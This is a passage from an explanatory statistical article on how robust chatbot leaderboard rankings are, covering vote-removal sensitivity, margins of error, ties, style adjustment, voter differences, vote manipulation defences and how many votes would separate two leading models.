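4. Refit the model to the remaining votes and see whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, go on to the next closest rival.

The estimate in step 2 comes from *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020), which developed it for studies in economics. The method gives every data point a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the result changes as each point's weight starts to fall. Adding up these effects replaces the search through combinations, so the check takes under three minutes on a personal computer.

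Because the last step refits the model exactly, any set of votes the check reports does change the leader. If the check finds no small set, one might still exist, because the shortcut may overlook votes that have little effect when removed one at a time but a large effect when removed together.

### Why upset losses weigh so much

Maximum likelihood makes each model's predicted wins match its actual wins. Write y for the result of a battle (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and p for the fitted chance of winning. Over all of a model's battles, the differences y − p add up to zero. Taking out one battle leaves the sum off by that battle's y − p, and the score has to move until the sum is zero again. If we treat the opponents' scores as known, the move is

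change in score ≈ −(y − p) / (sum of p(1 − p))

The sum in the denominator is the information from the earlier section on margins, which was 24 in the example where A won 60 of 100 battles. Removing one of A's losses therefore raises A's rating by 0.6/24 = 0.025, or 4.3 points. An exact refit, with 60 wins in 99 battles, gives 4.4 points. Removing a win lowers A's rating by only 2.9 points, because a win was more likely than a loss.

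So a vote affects a model's score more when the fit gave its outcome a lower probability. The value of y − p is −0.5 when a model loses to an equal and −0.95 when it loses to a model it should beat 95% of the time, so removing the second loss raises its score nearly twice as much. Removing a win over that weaker model, where y − p is 0.05, changes the score only a nineteenth as much as removing the loss.

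Battles between the two leaders also have a large effect on the gap, because each one moves their scores in opposite directions. If both scores are based on the same amount of information, removing one such battle changes the gap about as much as removing an upset loss. If one leader has fewer votes, removing one of its upset losses changes the gap the most.

(The formula in the appendix by Huang and colleagues has an extra factor of p(1 − p), which would make a 95% upset count for less than a loss to an equal. Oyarhoseini and colleagues give the standard version without it. The reported swaps don't depend on the printed formula, since Huang and colleagues confirmed each one by refitting.)

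### How many removals it took

The 57,477 votes are an old public release from Chatbot Arena, with two preview versions of GPT-4 at the top. In the two decisive votes, one of these versions lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7b, the latter ranked 45th. One voter had asked how to make Python classes that people can install, and the other had asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a student's CV. The ranking is calculated only from which models were compared and which won, so any other loss by the same model to the same opponents would have had the same influence.

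Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran a similar check on the same release and also counted how many votes they had to reverse, swapping the winner and loser, to change the leader. The table shows the smallest numbers each team found.

| Data set | Votes or games | Removals (Huang and colleagues) | Removals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
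| Chatbot Arena, judged by a language model | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (web development) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| Top-ten men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Reversing a vote between two equally rated models has the same effect as removing two votes, because it takes away one result and adds the opposite one. Most rows fit this pattern, such as MT-bench, with 92 removals and 46 reversals. Where the teams disagree about how many removals are needed, the smaller number is more reliable if both fitted the same scores, because finding one set of votes that changes the leader proves that a set of that size is enough. The two figures for WebDev Arena differ tenfold, which is too much to trust either without knowing why.

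### How close the two leaders were

Huang and colleagues also removed votes at random, 100 times for each data set. When they removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77% of the trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97%. On every other data set, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials when they removed 1%.

These percentages imply that the lead was very small. Removing 1% of the votes at random typically moves a gap by about a tenth of its standard error. The leader kept first place in 77% of those trials, so its lead must have been about 0.07 standard errors. The trials that removed 0.1% give a similar estimate, 0.06. With no other evidence, the chance that the leader was the better model was therefore about 53%. Carbon's lead over Argon is much larger, about 1.2 standard errors.

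A lead that two votes can overturn is never statistically significant at the 5% level. According to a bound by Broderick and colleagues, removing m data points can shift an estimate by at most about √m standard errors. Removing two votes can therefore shift it by up to 1.4 standard errors and removing three by up to 1.7, while significance requires a lead of 1.96. Calculating the margin of error on the gap between the two GPT-4 versions would already have shown that they were statistically tied.

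Removing a few votes can also change rankings that use intervals. Huang and colleagues repeated the check with the older interval-based ranks, where several models can share first place. On the same release, removing 29 votes let another model join those in first place. Any model near the edge of the tie can change the set by moving slightly, so this doesn't quite test whether a clear lead can disappear. On Search Arena, a ranking of models that search the web, changing the tied set took 25 removals, while swapping the top two models by score took 61.

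Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter condition, counting a reversal only if the lower model overtook the higher one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes to the data on average as reversing the order of the scores alone. They tested it on the pair of neighbouring places in each data set where it looked easiest, rather than on first place. In the Chatbot Arena release, that pair was 22nd and 23rd place. Reversing their scores took 2 removals, and doing so with no overlap between the intervals took 19.

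### Bad votes or a near-tie

Broderick, who is also the senior author of the Chatbot Arena study, told MIT News that many of the influential votes may have been user errors. In some cases one answer seemed clearly better but the user picked the other, perhaps through a misclick or inattention. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 compare the two decisive pairs of answers. It picked the GPT-4 answer both times and rated the differences as easy to see.

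But the check picks out surprising results, so it will find odd-looking votes even in data without errors. A model that wins 95% of its battles against a weak opponent still loses one in twenty, and the check picks out those losses. The votes may also have been sincere. For the CV, the weaker model suggested chatbots and image recognition, while GPT-4 suggested memory allocators and compilers, and a student might well prefer the weaker model's suggestions.

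The basketball results are better evidence that a few data points can change first place even without voter error. NBA results don't depend on votes, yet removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Broderick and colleagues had already shown, with simulated data from a simple regression, that a result can depend on a few data points even when the model is exactly right and the data contain no errors. This sensitivity depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise.

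Huang and colleagues report a more direct test in their appendix. Unseating the leader required removing 2 votes from the full data, 38 after they excluded all battles involving the second-placed GPT-4 version, and 63 after they excluded the models in second to fifth place. The voters came from the same crowd each time, but each exclusion left the leader's nearest rival farther behind.

MT-bench was the only chatbot data set in the study where changing the leader took more than 1% of the votes. It has 80 carefully designed questions and only six models, and most of its voters were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert voters and the questions made its ranking more robust. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because changing the leader also took more than 1% of the votes (40 of 2,400) in a version judged by a language model. The number of votes per model doesn't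 explain it either, since MT-bench averages fewer, about 1,100 compared with 1,800 in the Chatbot Arena release. A large lead over the second-place model would also make first place hard to change, regardless of who votes.

So the two-vote result mostly reflects a near-tie, which the margins of error also show. Vote quality still matters indirectly, because careless votes shrink the gaps between models and make near-ties more common. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that narrow gaps make the ranking sensitive to a few votes, and they recommend asking voters how confident they are and using questions that separate models better. Oyarhoseini and colleagues conclude that a fragile ranking calls for cautious reporting and more data, but doesn't prove that the data are invalid.

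### What it would take to unseat Carbon

The same formula gives a rough estimate for the November table. Carbon has 4,262 votes against opponents of similar strength, so its information is about 4,262/4, or 1,066. Removing one of its wins lowers its score by 0.5/1,066 on the natural scale, or about 0.08 points. Someone would have to remove about 85 wins, or turn about 43 wins into losses, to erase Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon. They would have to remove about 250 wins to push Carbon's whole interval below Argon's. These figures ignore Arena's weighting of battles.

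The 85 votes are about 0.0009% of the 9.24 million in the text ranking, a smaller share than the 0.0035% in the GPT-4 case, although overturning Carbon's lead takes over 40 times as many removals. The percentage is misleading because nearly all the votes on a large leaderboard are about other models, and the 85 votes are 2% of the votes involving Carbon.

Even that 2% measures the size of the lead, not its certainty. If Carbon had a hundred times as many votes and the same win rate, its own margin of error would shrink from ±10 to ±1, but removing 2% of its votes, about 8,500, would still erase the lead. For the same reason, Broderick and colleagues could overturn some highly significant findings in economics by removing less than 1% of the data. They don't recommend discarding such results, only being more careful about applying them to people who differ somewhat from those in the sample.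 A 7-point lead could likewise disappear if the voters were slightly different, however many there were.

### Careless votes

Removing hand-picked votes shows the worst case. Careless votes distort the ranking less per vote because their errors are spread across all models. If a tenth of all votes were coin flips, a true 7-point lead between two closely matched models would shrink to about 6.3 points, but the better model would still lead on average.

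Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested this on the same public release by replacing some of the votes with random ones. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they followed fell from 36th to 41st place, another rose from 39th to 34th, and the third stayed 21st. With 1%, only one moved, by two places. None of the three was near the top. The effect there depends on how close the leaders are.

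Nobody knows what share of Arena's real voters are careless. Individual careless votes are also hard to recognize, because honest people often disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and no time limit. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement never exceeded about 0.27. Discarding every vote that other people disagreed with would therefore remove many sincere ones. Zhao and colleagues think it may work better to compare how each user ranks the models overall, since people tend to agree more about models than about single answers.

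### Dishonest votes and the defences against them

Dishonest voters can all push in the same direction, so it takes fewer of them to change first place. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many by adding votes to an offline copy of the 2024 leaderboard. About 560 dishonest votes moved the leader, which had 14,514 real votes, down to second place. About 700 moved the second-placed model, which had 20,071 real votes, up to first. Min and colleagues likewise found that a few hundred votes among 1.7 million could change the top ranks.

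These numbers apply only to the leaderboards of that time, and only if the site's defences fail to stop the votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. They also found that models in second to fourth place were harder to move up than those further down, partly because they had been in more battles.

The team behind the offline simulation told the site about the problem in August 2024 and worked with it on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding logins and another test to tell people from programs. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues still got 100 automated test votes past the bot checks, voting "tie" every time to avoid distorting the ranking.

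When the simulation study came out in January 2025, the site said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues point out that dishonest votes are hard to detect when a group spreads them among its members or a user mixes them with honest ones, so the site's statement is only modestly reassuring.

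## What the published margins leave out

The calculation behind Carbon's ±10 treats votes as independent and gives each model a single score. Both are simplifications, and a reader can roughly estimate some of what they leave out.

### Several votes from one person

Someone who likes short answers in one battle will probably like them in the next, so a second vote from the same person adds less information than a vote from someone new. If everyone casts m votes, and two votes by the same person have a correlation of r, the variance of an average grows by the factor

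1 + (m − 1)r

By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. The correlation between votes from the same user, r, is unknown. If r were 0.1 and two models were equal overall, most users would have between about a 34% and a 66% chance of preferring the first. The variance would then rise by 17% and the margin by 8%, so Carbon's ±10 would become ±10.8.

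The average of 2.7 understates the problem because a few people vote far more than the rest. The relevant number is how many votes the person behind a typical vote has cast. LMSYS (2023) released about 33,000 votes with anonymized user IDs, and Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, counted 13,383 users in them. Only 115 of these users had been in at least 25 battles, but they averaged about 59 queries each and supplied roughly a fifth of the votes. Averaging over votes instead of people raises m from 2.5 to about 25. With the same r, the variance would be 3.4 times as large.

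That is too pessimistic for one model's score, because the extra variance in that score depends mainly on how often the same person judged that model. The 2023 votes covered 20 models, so each model took part in about a tenth of the battles. The extra variance therefore shrinks to a tenth, and the margin grows by about 11%. Carbon competes with many more models, so repeated voters probably widen its margin by less than 11%, unless r is much larger than 0.1.

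Bootstrapping by user directly checks how much repeated voting by the same people widens the margins. Each draw picks a user instead of a battle and includes all of that user's votes. The sandwich formula can be adjusted in the same way, by adding up each user's differences from the fit before squaring them. If the new margins are 10% wider than the old ones, repeated voting accounts for the difference. Anyone can do this with the 2023 release, but not with Carbon's votes, most of which are private.

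Heavy voters matter less on some sites. On SEAL Showdown, people with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of all battles, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Repeated prompts cause the same kind of problem as repeated voters, so Arena limits how many votes it keeps on its most common prompts. This filter removed about 10% of all votes when Arena tightened it in July 2025.

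### Ties

About 23% of Carbon's votes were ties. Counting a tie as half a win is a convenient workaround, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that one side always wins. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) starts from two older models that allow ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, a voter picks a winner only if the difference between the answers exceeds a threshold. In the Davidson model, the chance of a tie is proportional to the square root of the product of the two chatbots' strengths. Each model has one extra parameter that sets how common ties are, and in both, ties are more likely between chatbots of similar strength.

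For the earlier example of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the choice changes the lead considerably:

| Treatment of ties | Lead |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 70 points |
| Rao-Kupper | 74 points |
| Davidson | 89 points |
| Left out | 89 points |

The treatment of ties affects the size of a lead more than the certainty of first place. Between two closely matched models with 23% ties, the Davidson model increases both the lead and its margin by about 30%. Carbon's lead over Argon would go from 7 ±11 to about 9 ±15, which is still a statistical tie. If every pair of models met equally often, the Davidson model would rank them in exactly the same order as the half-win rule, because both fits match each model's wins plus half its ties.

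The way ties are counted can change the order if some models tie more often than others. Suppose that against the same opponents, model A has 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties, while model B has 52 wins, 38 losses and 10 ties. B leads 57% to 55% if ties count as half-wins, but A leads 60% to 58% if ties are excluded.

Ameli and colleagues found that tie rates do vary like this. The two older statistical models, which used a single tie setting for all pairs, had errors above 10% on ties. Their own version gives each language model its own tie parameters and adds the contributions of the two in a battle. This cut the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude, and they report a comparable improvement for wins and losses. These figures measure how closely the statistical model reproduces the votes. Extra parameters nearly always improve that fit, and even a large improvement doesn't imply a different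 leader.

The quickest check is to compare Arena's text rankings with and without ties, which gave Carbon nearly the same lead in mid-November.

### Length and formatting

Voters prefer longer answers. Scale AI reports that on Showdown, answers 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time.

Arena's adjustment for this comes from Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry formula as if it were another competitor:

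P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g·z)))

Here z is the difference in length divided by the total length of both answers, and g is how strongly voters respond to it. Dividing by the total makes a 20-token difference small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) but large between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). The fit can estimate g because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. The method has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect.

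Suppose model A beats model B 55% of the time only because its answers are longer. A would lead by 35 points in a fit that ignores length, but the two models would tie in a fit that adjusts for it.

When Li and colleagues first applied the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. On Showdown, adjustments moved GPT-5 Chat from a tie for second to first and Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. Adjusting for length alone caused the same drop for Gemini.

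The adjusted version is apparently now the default for Arena's text ranking. In August 2025 Arena switched its search ranking back to ordinary Bradley-Terry because style affected search answers differently, which implies that other rankings were using the adjustment. A forum user, andreferretti, also complained in *Text style control is out of sync* that the downloadable rankings lacked a model in the website's top ten. Arena publishes its past text rankings both with and without the adjustment, so readers don't have to rely on these hints.

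If the two versions have different leaders, neither is simply the correct one. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer answers that may also be better, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate length from quality. Showdown also adjusts for loading time, because its voters tended to prefer slower answers. That adjustment alone moved one version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Scale AI suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of quality, but the slower models may have produced better answers.

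The margin on an adjusted score includes the uncertainty about how much voters favor longer answers, but not the effect of choosing which features to adjust for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to those features, and every such choice produces a somewhat different ranking with its own margins.

### Voters with different tastes

Suppose half of all voters prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, and the other half prefer B 80% of the time. Within each group, the favorite leads by about 241 points. Across all voters, each model wins half the battles, so their fitted ratings are equal no matter how many votes are collected.

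Which model comes first then depends on who visits the site. If A's supporters made up 51.7% of voters instead of 50%, A would lead by 7 points, the same as Carbon's lead over Argon. At 60%, A would lead by 42 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in the November table. Real groups of voters are unlikely to disagree this sharply about two leading chatbots, but a much milder split could still change a lead of a few points.

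*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the overall results can hide, using an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In another, ten equally large groups each have a different order, chosen so that every pair of models gets the same head-to-head result as in the first population. The Bradley-Terry ranking is therefore alphabetical in both. The top three models include everyone's favorite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of people like least.

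Haghtalab and colleagues propose a remedy called local stability, which requires that, for every k, at most 1/k of users prefer any given model outside the top k to every model in it. The first population's ranking fails at k = 3, because 40% of people prefer f to a, b and c. They also found failures in experiments built from LMArena data, where their own method did better. But the limit at k = 1 is 100%, so the condition doesn't restrict which model comes first. Failing it is a criticism of the shortlist that people take from a leaderboard. Their method also needs more comparisons per user as k grows, and the 2024 users averaged 2.7.

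To measure how much real voters differ, Gârbacea and colleagues computed a separate ranking for each of the 115 heavy voters. With Bradley-Terry scores, the correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one averaged only 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

Most of that result could be noise. With about 59 battles spread over 20 models, each model gets around six, and the vote-count rule gives a margin of roughly ±280 points. Even a person who agreed perfectly with the crowd would often get a very different ranking. With Elo ratings, the same people's votes gave an average correlation of 0.43. Elo ratings barely move from their starting value after a few battles, so a simpler explanation for the difference is that Bradley-Terry ratings swing too much on tiny samples. Gârbacea and colleagues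 instead take it to mean that Bradley-Terry picks up individual taste better. Ranking the models from 59 votes drawn at random from the whole crowd would show how low the correlation gets from noise alone.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) studied HUMAINE, a human evaluation that records voters' backgrounds. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older voters and ranked first among them. Some of these shifts will be due to chance, though larger groups give steadier evidence. In the HUMAINE votes that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used, the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes on 15 models, which gives margins of about ±50 points.

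Bradley-Terry scores have a clear meaning as an average even when tastes differ, although Haghtalab and colleagues argue that they may then not represent what people want in any meaningful way. Even if the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation, the true scores that Chiang and colleagues define are those that would best predict an unlimited number of votes, and the sandwich margins still apply to them. In the example with two opposed groups, a tie is the right answer for a company that has to choose one model for both, but it is wrong for almost every individual user.

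### Different prompts

The mix of questions affects the average in the same way. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on movie recommendations. Those win rates correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 points on Arena's scale. Thirty prompts are too few to measure either lead well, but the difference between the topics is far too large to be due to chance.

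*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* replaces each model's single score with a line, made up of a base score and a slope for how the score changes with some feature of the prompt. Its example uses about 55,000 public Arena votes, five models, and prompt length as the feature. The lines cross, so the estimated order changes with length. The range of plausible ranks is narrow for short prompts and widens for longer ones, until the votes no longer support any order among several of the models. Prompts in the 2024 Arena data averaged only about 95 tokens, so estimates for very long prompts rely heavily on the assumption that the lines stay straight.

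Arena's prompts also change when the site changes. Since May 2026, it has counted battles from ordinary chats, which contain longer and harder prompts and more coding, according to its changelog. A model's score can therefore change even if the model and voters' tastes stay the same.

Readers with a particular use in mind can consult Arena's separate lists for expert-level prompts and for several occupations, but these have wider margins because they draw on fewer votes. Expert prompts made up 5.5% of the total when Arena introduced that list. If Carbon's votes follow the same pattern, it has about 234 votes on expert prompts and a margin of about ±45 points, which is too wide to separate it from any other model in the top ten.

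### Different leaderboards

Prompts differ most between whole leaderboards. The weekly tables from IT之家 for 16 to 22 November have different leaders for text and web development:

| Model | Text | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1st, 1527 ±10 | 4th, 1769 ±15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th, 1503 ±9 (Max setting) | 1st, 1824 ±16 (xHigh setting) |

Carbon leads by 24 ±13 points in text, and Fable leads by 55 ±22 in web development, so chance doesn't explain why the two rankings have different leaders. The scores can't be compared across the two rankings, because each has its own scale. Fable 5.2 also led Arena's ranking of agents, which carry out longer tasks, with Carbon fourth. That ranking uses preferences as well as signals from people's work sessions, such as whether users download the files or express disapproval. Which model is best on Arena therefore depends on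 the ranking.

Even coding is too broad a category for some purposes. In May 2026 Arena wrote that combined leaderboards hide key differences between coding models, and it added separate views for different kinds of web development.

Rival sites aren't a useful check on Carbon because they don't test the same models. GPT-5.2 Chat and Gemini 3 Flash, which shared first place on Scale AI's Showdown in early 2026, are both generations older than Carbon, so that ranking can't support or contradict Carbon's lead.

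In an older comparison, two sites roughly agreed on the gap between two models but disagreed about first place. In the public Arena votes that Neuhof and Benjamini scored, Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place, 44 points ahead of o3. On Showdown in September 2025, it led o3 by 35 points, but several models, including three versions of Claude Opus, scored higher. The method of voting may explain part of the disagreement. Showdown interrupts people during ordinary chats, and one of the two answers always comes from the model they were already using. Only 12.4% of its prompts involve coding. Showdown also has a different list of models and makes different adjustments, so nobody can attribute the disagreement to the voters alone.

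France's government runs its own site, compar:IA, where people mostly write in French. Its ranking put Mistral Medium 3.1, from a French company, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba, according to an undated article by aivancity. The model may write better French, or the site's users may have different tastes in style. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* describes the ranking as a record of users' preferences, not of factual accuracy.

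### Whether experts agree with the crowd

Chiang and colleagues tested whether voters recognize good answers by giving 160 battles to experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley. The experts spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked the facts online. Every battle was between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Voters agreed with individual experts 72.8% to 83.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time on one pairing and 79.4% on the other.

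The figures look reassuring, but the pairings were lopsided, which makes agreement easy. Against Llama, the crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. Two people who voted at random with those frequencies would agree in

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6%

of battles. The actual figure was 72.8%. The other three comparisons between crowd and expert were above their chance levels, by about 5 to 12 percentage points. With so few battles these differences are imprecise, but they show that the crowd and the experts often disagreed about individual answers.

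The crowd and the experts agreed about which model was better. The crowd's votes imply a lead over Llama of about 254 points, and the experts' votes imply a lead of 329 to 370. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the crowd's extra disagreement to mistakes and overlooked factual errors. If such errors are spread evenly, they shrink a gap without reversing it, as careless votes do.

That supports Arena's ranking of models that are hundreds of points apart. When models are only a few points apart, a slight preference shared by many voters, such as for confident answers, could outweigh a real difference in accuracy. Testing this would require experts to judge battles between close rivals such as Carbon and Argon.

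## How many more votes would separate the leaders

Carbon leads Argon by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. More votes would narrow that margin, and the vote-count rule (681 divided by the square root of the number of votes) gives a rough estimate of how many would separate the two.

### Planning for a given gap

Suppose two models are really 7 points apart, and each has n battles against other opponents of similar strength. Each score then has a margin of 681/√n, and the margin on the gap is 1.41 times as large:

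margin on the gap ≈ 963 / √n

For a margin of 7 points, √n has to be 963/7, or about 137.6. Each of the two models therefore needs about 19,000 battles, for a total of about 38,000.

If the two models face each other instead, every battle measures the gap between them directly, and n battles give a margin of 681/√n points. A margin of 7 points therefore takes about 9,500 battles. This is a quarter of the total for an indirect comparison, which needs two battles, one for each model, and each adds its own noise.

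If the margin of error and the true gap are both 7 points, the measured gap is as likely to fall below 7 as above it, so a test will detect the gap only half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the gap has to be 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96, which takes about twice as many votes ((2.80/1.96)² ≈ 2.04).

The same calculation for gaps of 3 and 15 points gives the other rows of this table.

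| True gap | Better model's win rate | Direct battles (50% chance) | Direct battles (80% chance) | Battles per model against others (50% chance) | Battles per model against others (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.4% | 51,500 | 105,000 | 103,000 | 211,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 9,500 | 19,300 | 18,900 | 38,700 |
| 15 | 52.2% | 2,100 | 4,200 | 4,100 | 8,400 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for the number of votes, not counting ties, needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference: 2.63/δ², where δ is the win rate minus one half. For a 7-point gap, that is about 26,000 direct votes. Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies a full study of about 731 votes. But a win rate from 50 votes has a margin of ±14 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be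 51%, in which case 731 votes would be far too few.

Planning around Carbon's observed 7-point lead carries a similar risk. If the true gap is 5 points, every number in the 7-point row would roughly double.

Ties would reduce the numbers in the table by about a quarter. A bigger uncertainty is that Arena's text scores seemed to keep an extra error of about 3 points however many votes a model had. If that error is independent for each model, the margin of error on the gap between two models can't fall below about 4 points. No number of votes would then reliably reveal a 3-point gap, and an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gap would take roughly 120,000 votes per model. If both models share the error, it cancels out and the table needs no correction for it. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

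### Starting from the votes Carbon and Argon have

In the November table, Carbon has 4,262 votes and Argon has 27,193. Those votes measure the gap between the two models about as precisely as 3,700 direct battles would. Reducing the margin of error to 7 points would take about 5,800 more direct battles, or about 10,300 more votes from battles between Carbon and other models.

An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 15,700 more direct battles or 63,000 more votes for Carbon. The second number is so large because most of the margin of error would by then come from uncertainty in Argon's score, which more votes for Carbon can't reduce.

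Argon had 4,892 votes in IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the table for 12 to 18 October, and gained about 22,300 in the next five weeks. At that pace, Carbon would collect 10,300 votes in a little over two weeks and 63,000 in 14 weeks. Argon held first place for less than 14 weeks, so a new model might well take first place before there were enough votes to separate the current leaders.

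Collecting direct battles would be even slower without a special arrangement. Arena typically gives each public model an equal chance of being picked. If 100 models were in rotation, only about 45 of Carbon's 4,500 weekly battles would be against Argon, and collecting 5,800 of them would take about two and a half years.

### Whether a 51% win rate is worth settling

Most people choosing a model don't need to know which of the leaders is first. If two models are 7 points apart, the lower-rated one would still win 49 of 100 direct comparisons. Price, speed and the kind of work matter more. In web development, for instance, Carbon is far behind Claude Fable 5.2.

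A small advantage can add up for a company that handles a million prompts a day. If users compared both models' answers to every prompt, they would prefer the better model about 510,000 times and the other 490,000 times. But the company's users and prompts differ from Arena's, so it would learn more from a test on its own prompts.

The votes would also be better used on larger gaps, since 19,300 direct battles would probably settle either one 7-point gap or four separate 15-point gaps. Developers have more reason than users to want a 7-point gap settled, because first place brings them publicity even when users would hardly notice the difference.

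### What direct battles leave unmeasured

A battle between the top two models helps determine which is better but gives no information about the models below them. Suppose ten equally strong models share 45,000 battles, 1,000 for each pair. The margin of error on the gap between any two models is ±9.6 points. If the site instead reserves 9,000 of those battles for the top two and spreads the rest evenly, the margin on their gap falls to ±6.0, while the margins on gaps among the other eight rise to ±10.8. This helps readers who only care about first place, and the others lose little precision. The tradeoff gets worse as the site reserves more battles for the leaders.

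*RSI Arena*, a small voting project, made this kind of choice in two votes (*RSI Arena*, 2026). The first ran for four days at a conference and online. The organizers drew pairs at random until the third day, when they began favouring models with close ratings. In the second vote, on 11 models, they did the same from the second day, later gave half of the battles to the models ranked third to fifth, and finally ran an extra round among three of the leaders. The first vote yielded only 1,291 usable votes from ordinary battles. Even if all of them had compared the same two models, the margin of error on the gap between their ratings would have been about ±19 points.

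Arena weights battles in its fit with the aim of making every pairing count equally. Thousands of extra battles between Carbon and Argon would therefore get about the same total weight in the published scores as the battles of any other pair. To make good use of them, Arena would have to publish the head-to-head result separately.

That result could also differ from what the gap in scores predicts. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict. For models from the same lab, the factor was 1.12. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ.

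Carbon and Argon are both Gemini 4 models. If these factors apply directly to score gaps, a 7-point lead would look like 8 to 10 points in direct battles between them, and a 50% chance of detecting it would take 5,000 to 7,500 battles instead of 9,500. But those battles would show which of the two people prefer when they see both, not how each does against the whole field, which is what a leaderboard score describes.

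### Choosing battles by what they add

Sites can try to save votes by choosing informative battles, which statisticians call active sampling. In the rule that Chiang and colleagues described in 2024, the chance of picking a pair is proportional to how much one more battle would shrink the confidence interval for its win rate. If the pair has had n battles and its results have a standard deviation of s, the chance is proportional to

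s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

If two pairs have the same s but one has 10 battles and the other has 1,000, the rule is about 930 times as likely to pick the first. It mostly picks pairs that have rarely met. It favours close contests only slightly, since s is 0.5 for an even pair and 0.22 for a pair where one side wins 95% of the time. The rule was designed to measure every pair's win rate, so it gives no priority to first place.

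To test it, Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and then generated artificial votes from those scores.

| Target | Active sampling | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates of pairs, to a precision of 0.2 | 4,400 votes | 6,800 votes |
| Scores, to a precision of 0.3 | 16,400 votes | 17,200 votes |

The saving was large for win rates but small for scores. Measuring a pair's win rate directly requires battles between those two models. A score draws on all of a model's battles, so the choice of opponents matters much less. A precision of 0.3 is about 52 points on Arena's scale, and narrowing that to 7 points would take about 55 times as many votes.

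In 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues proposed an alternative that focuses on one chosen model. Their method estimates how much each possible battle would narrow that model's interval, adds the battle that would narrow it most, and repeats. Instead of collecting real votes, the researchers counted each added battle as a win for the higher-rated model. After 12 added battles, the interval had shrunk by 0.37% on average, compared with 0.32% under a rule modelled on Arena's and 0.02% with random pairs.

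Most of the advantage over random pairs probably comes from including the chosen model, since a random pair usually leaves it out. There isn't much more to gain, because a model with 1,800 battles, the average in the main data set, gets an interval about 0.33% narrower from 12 more even battles, whichever equal opponents it meets. For Carbon, returning to battles at all would matter far more than a clever choice of opponents.

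### Looking more than once

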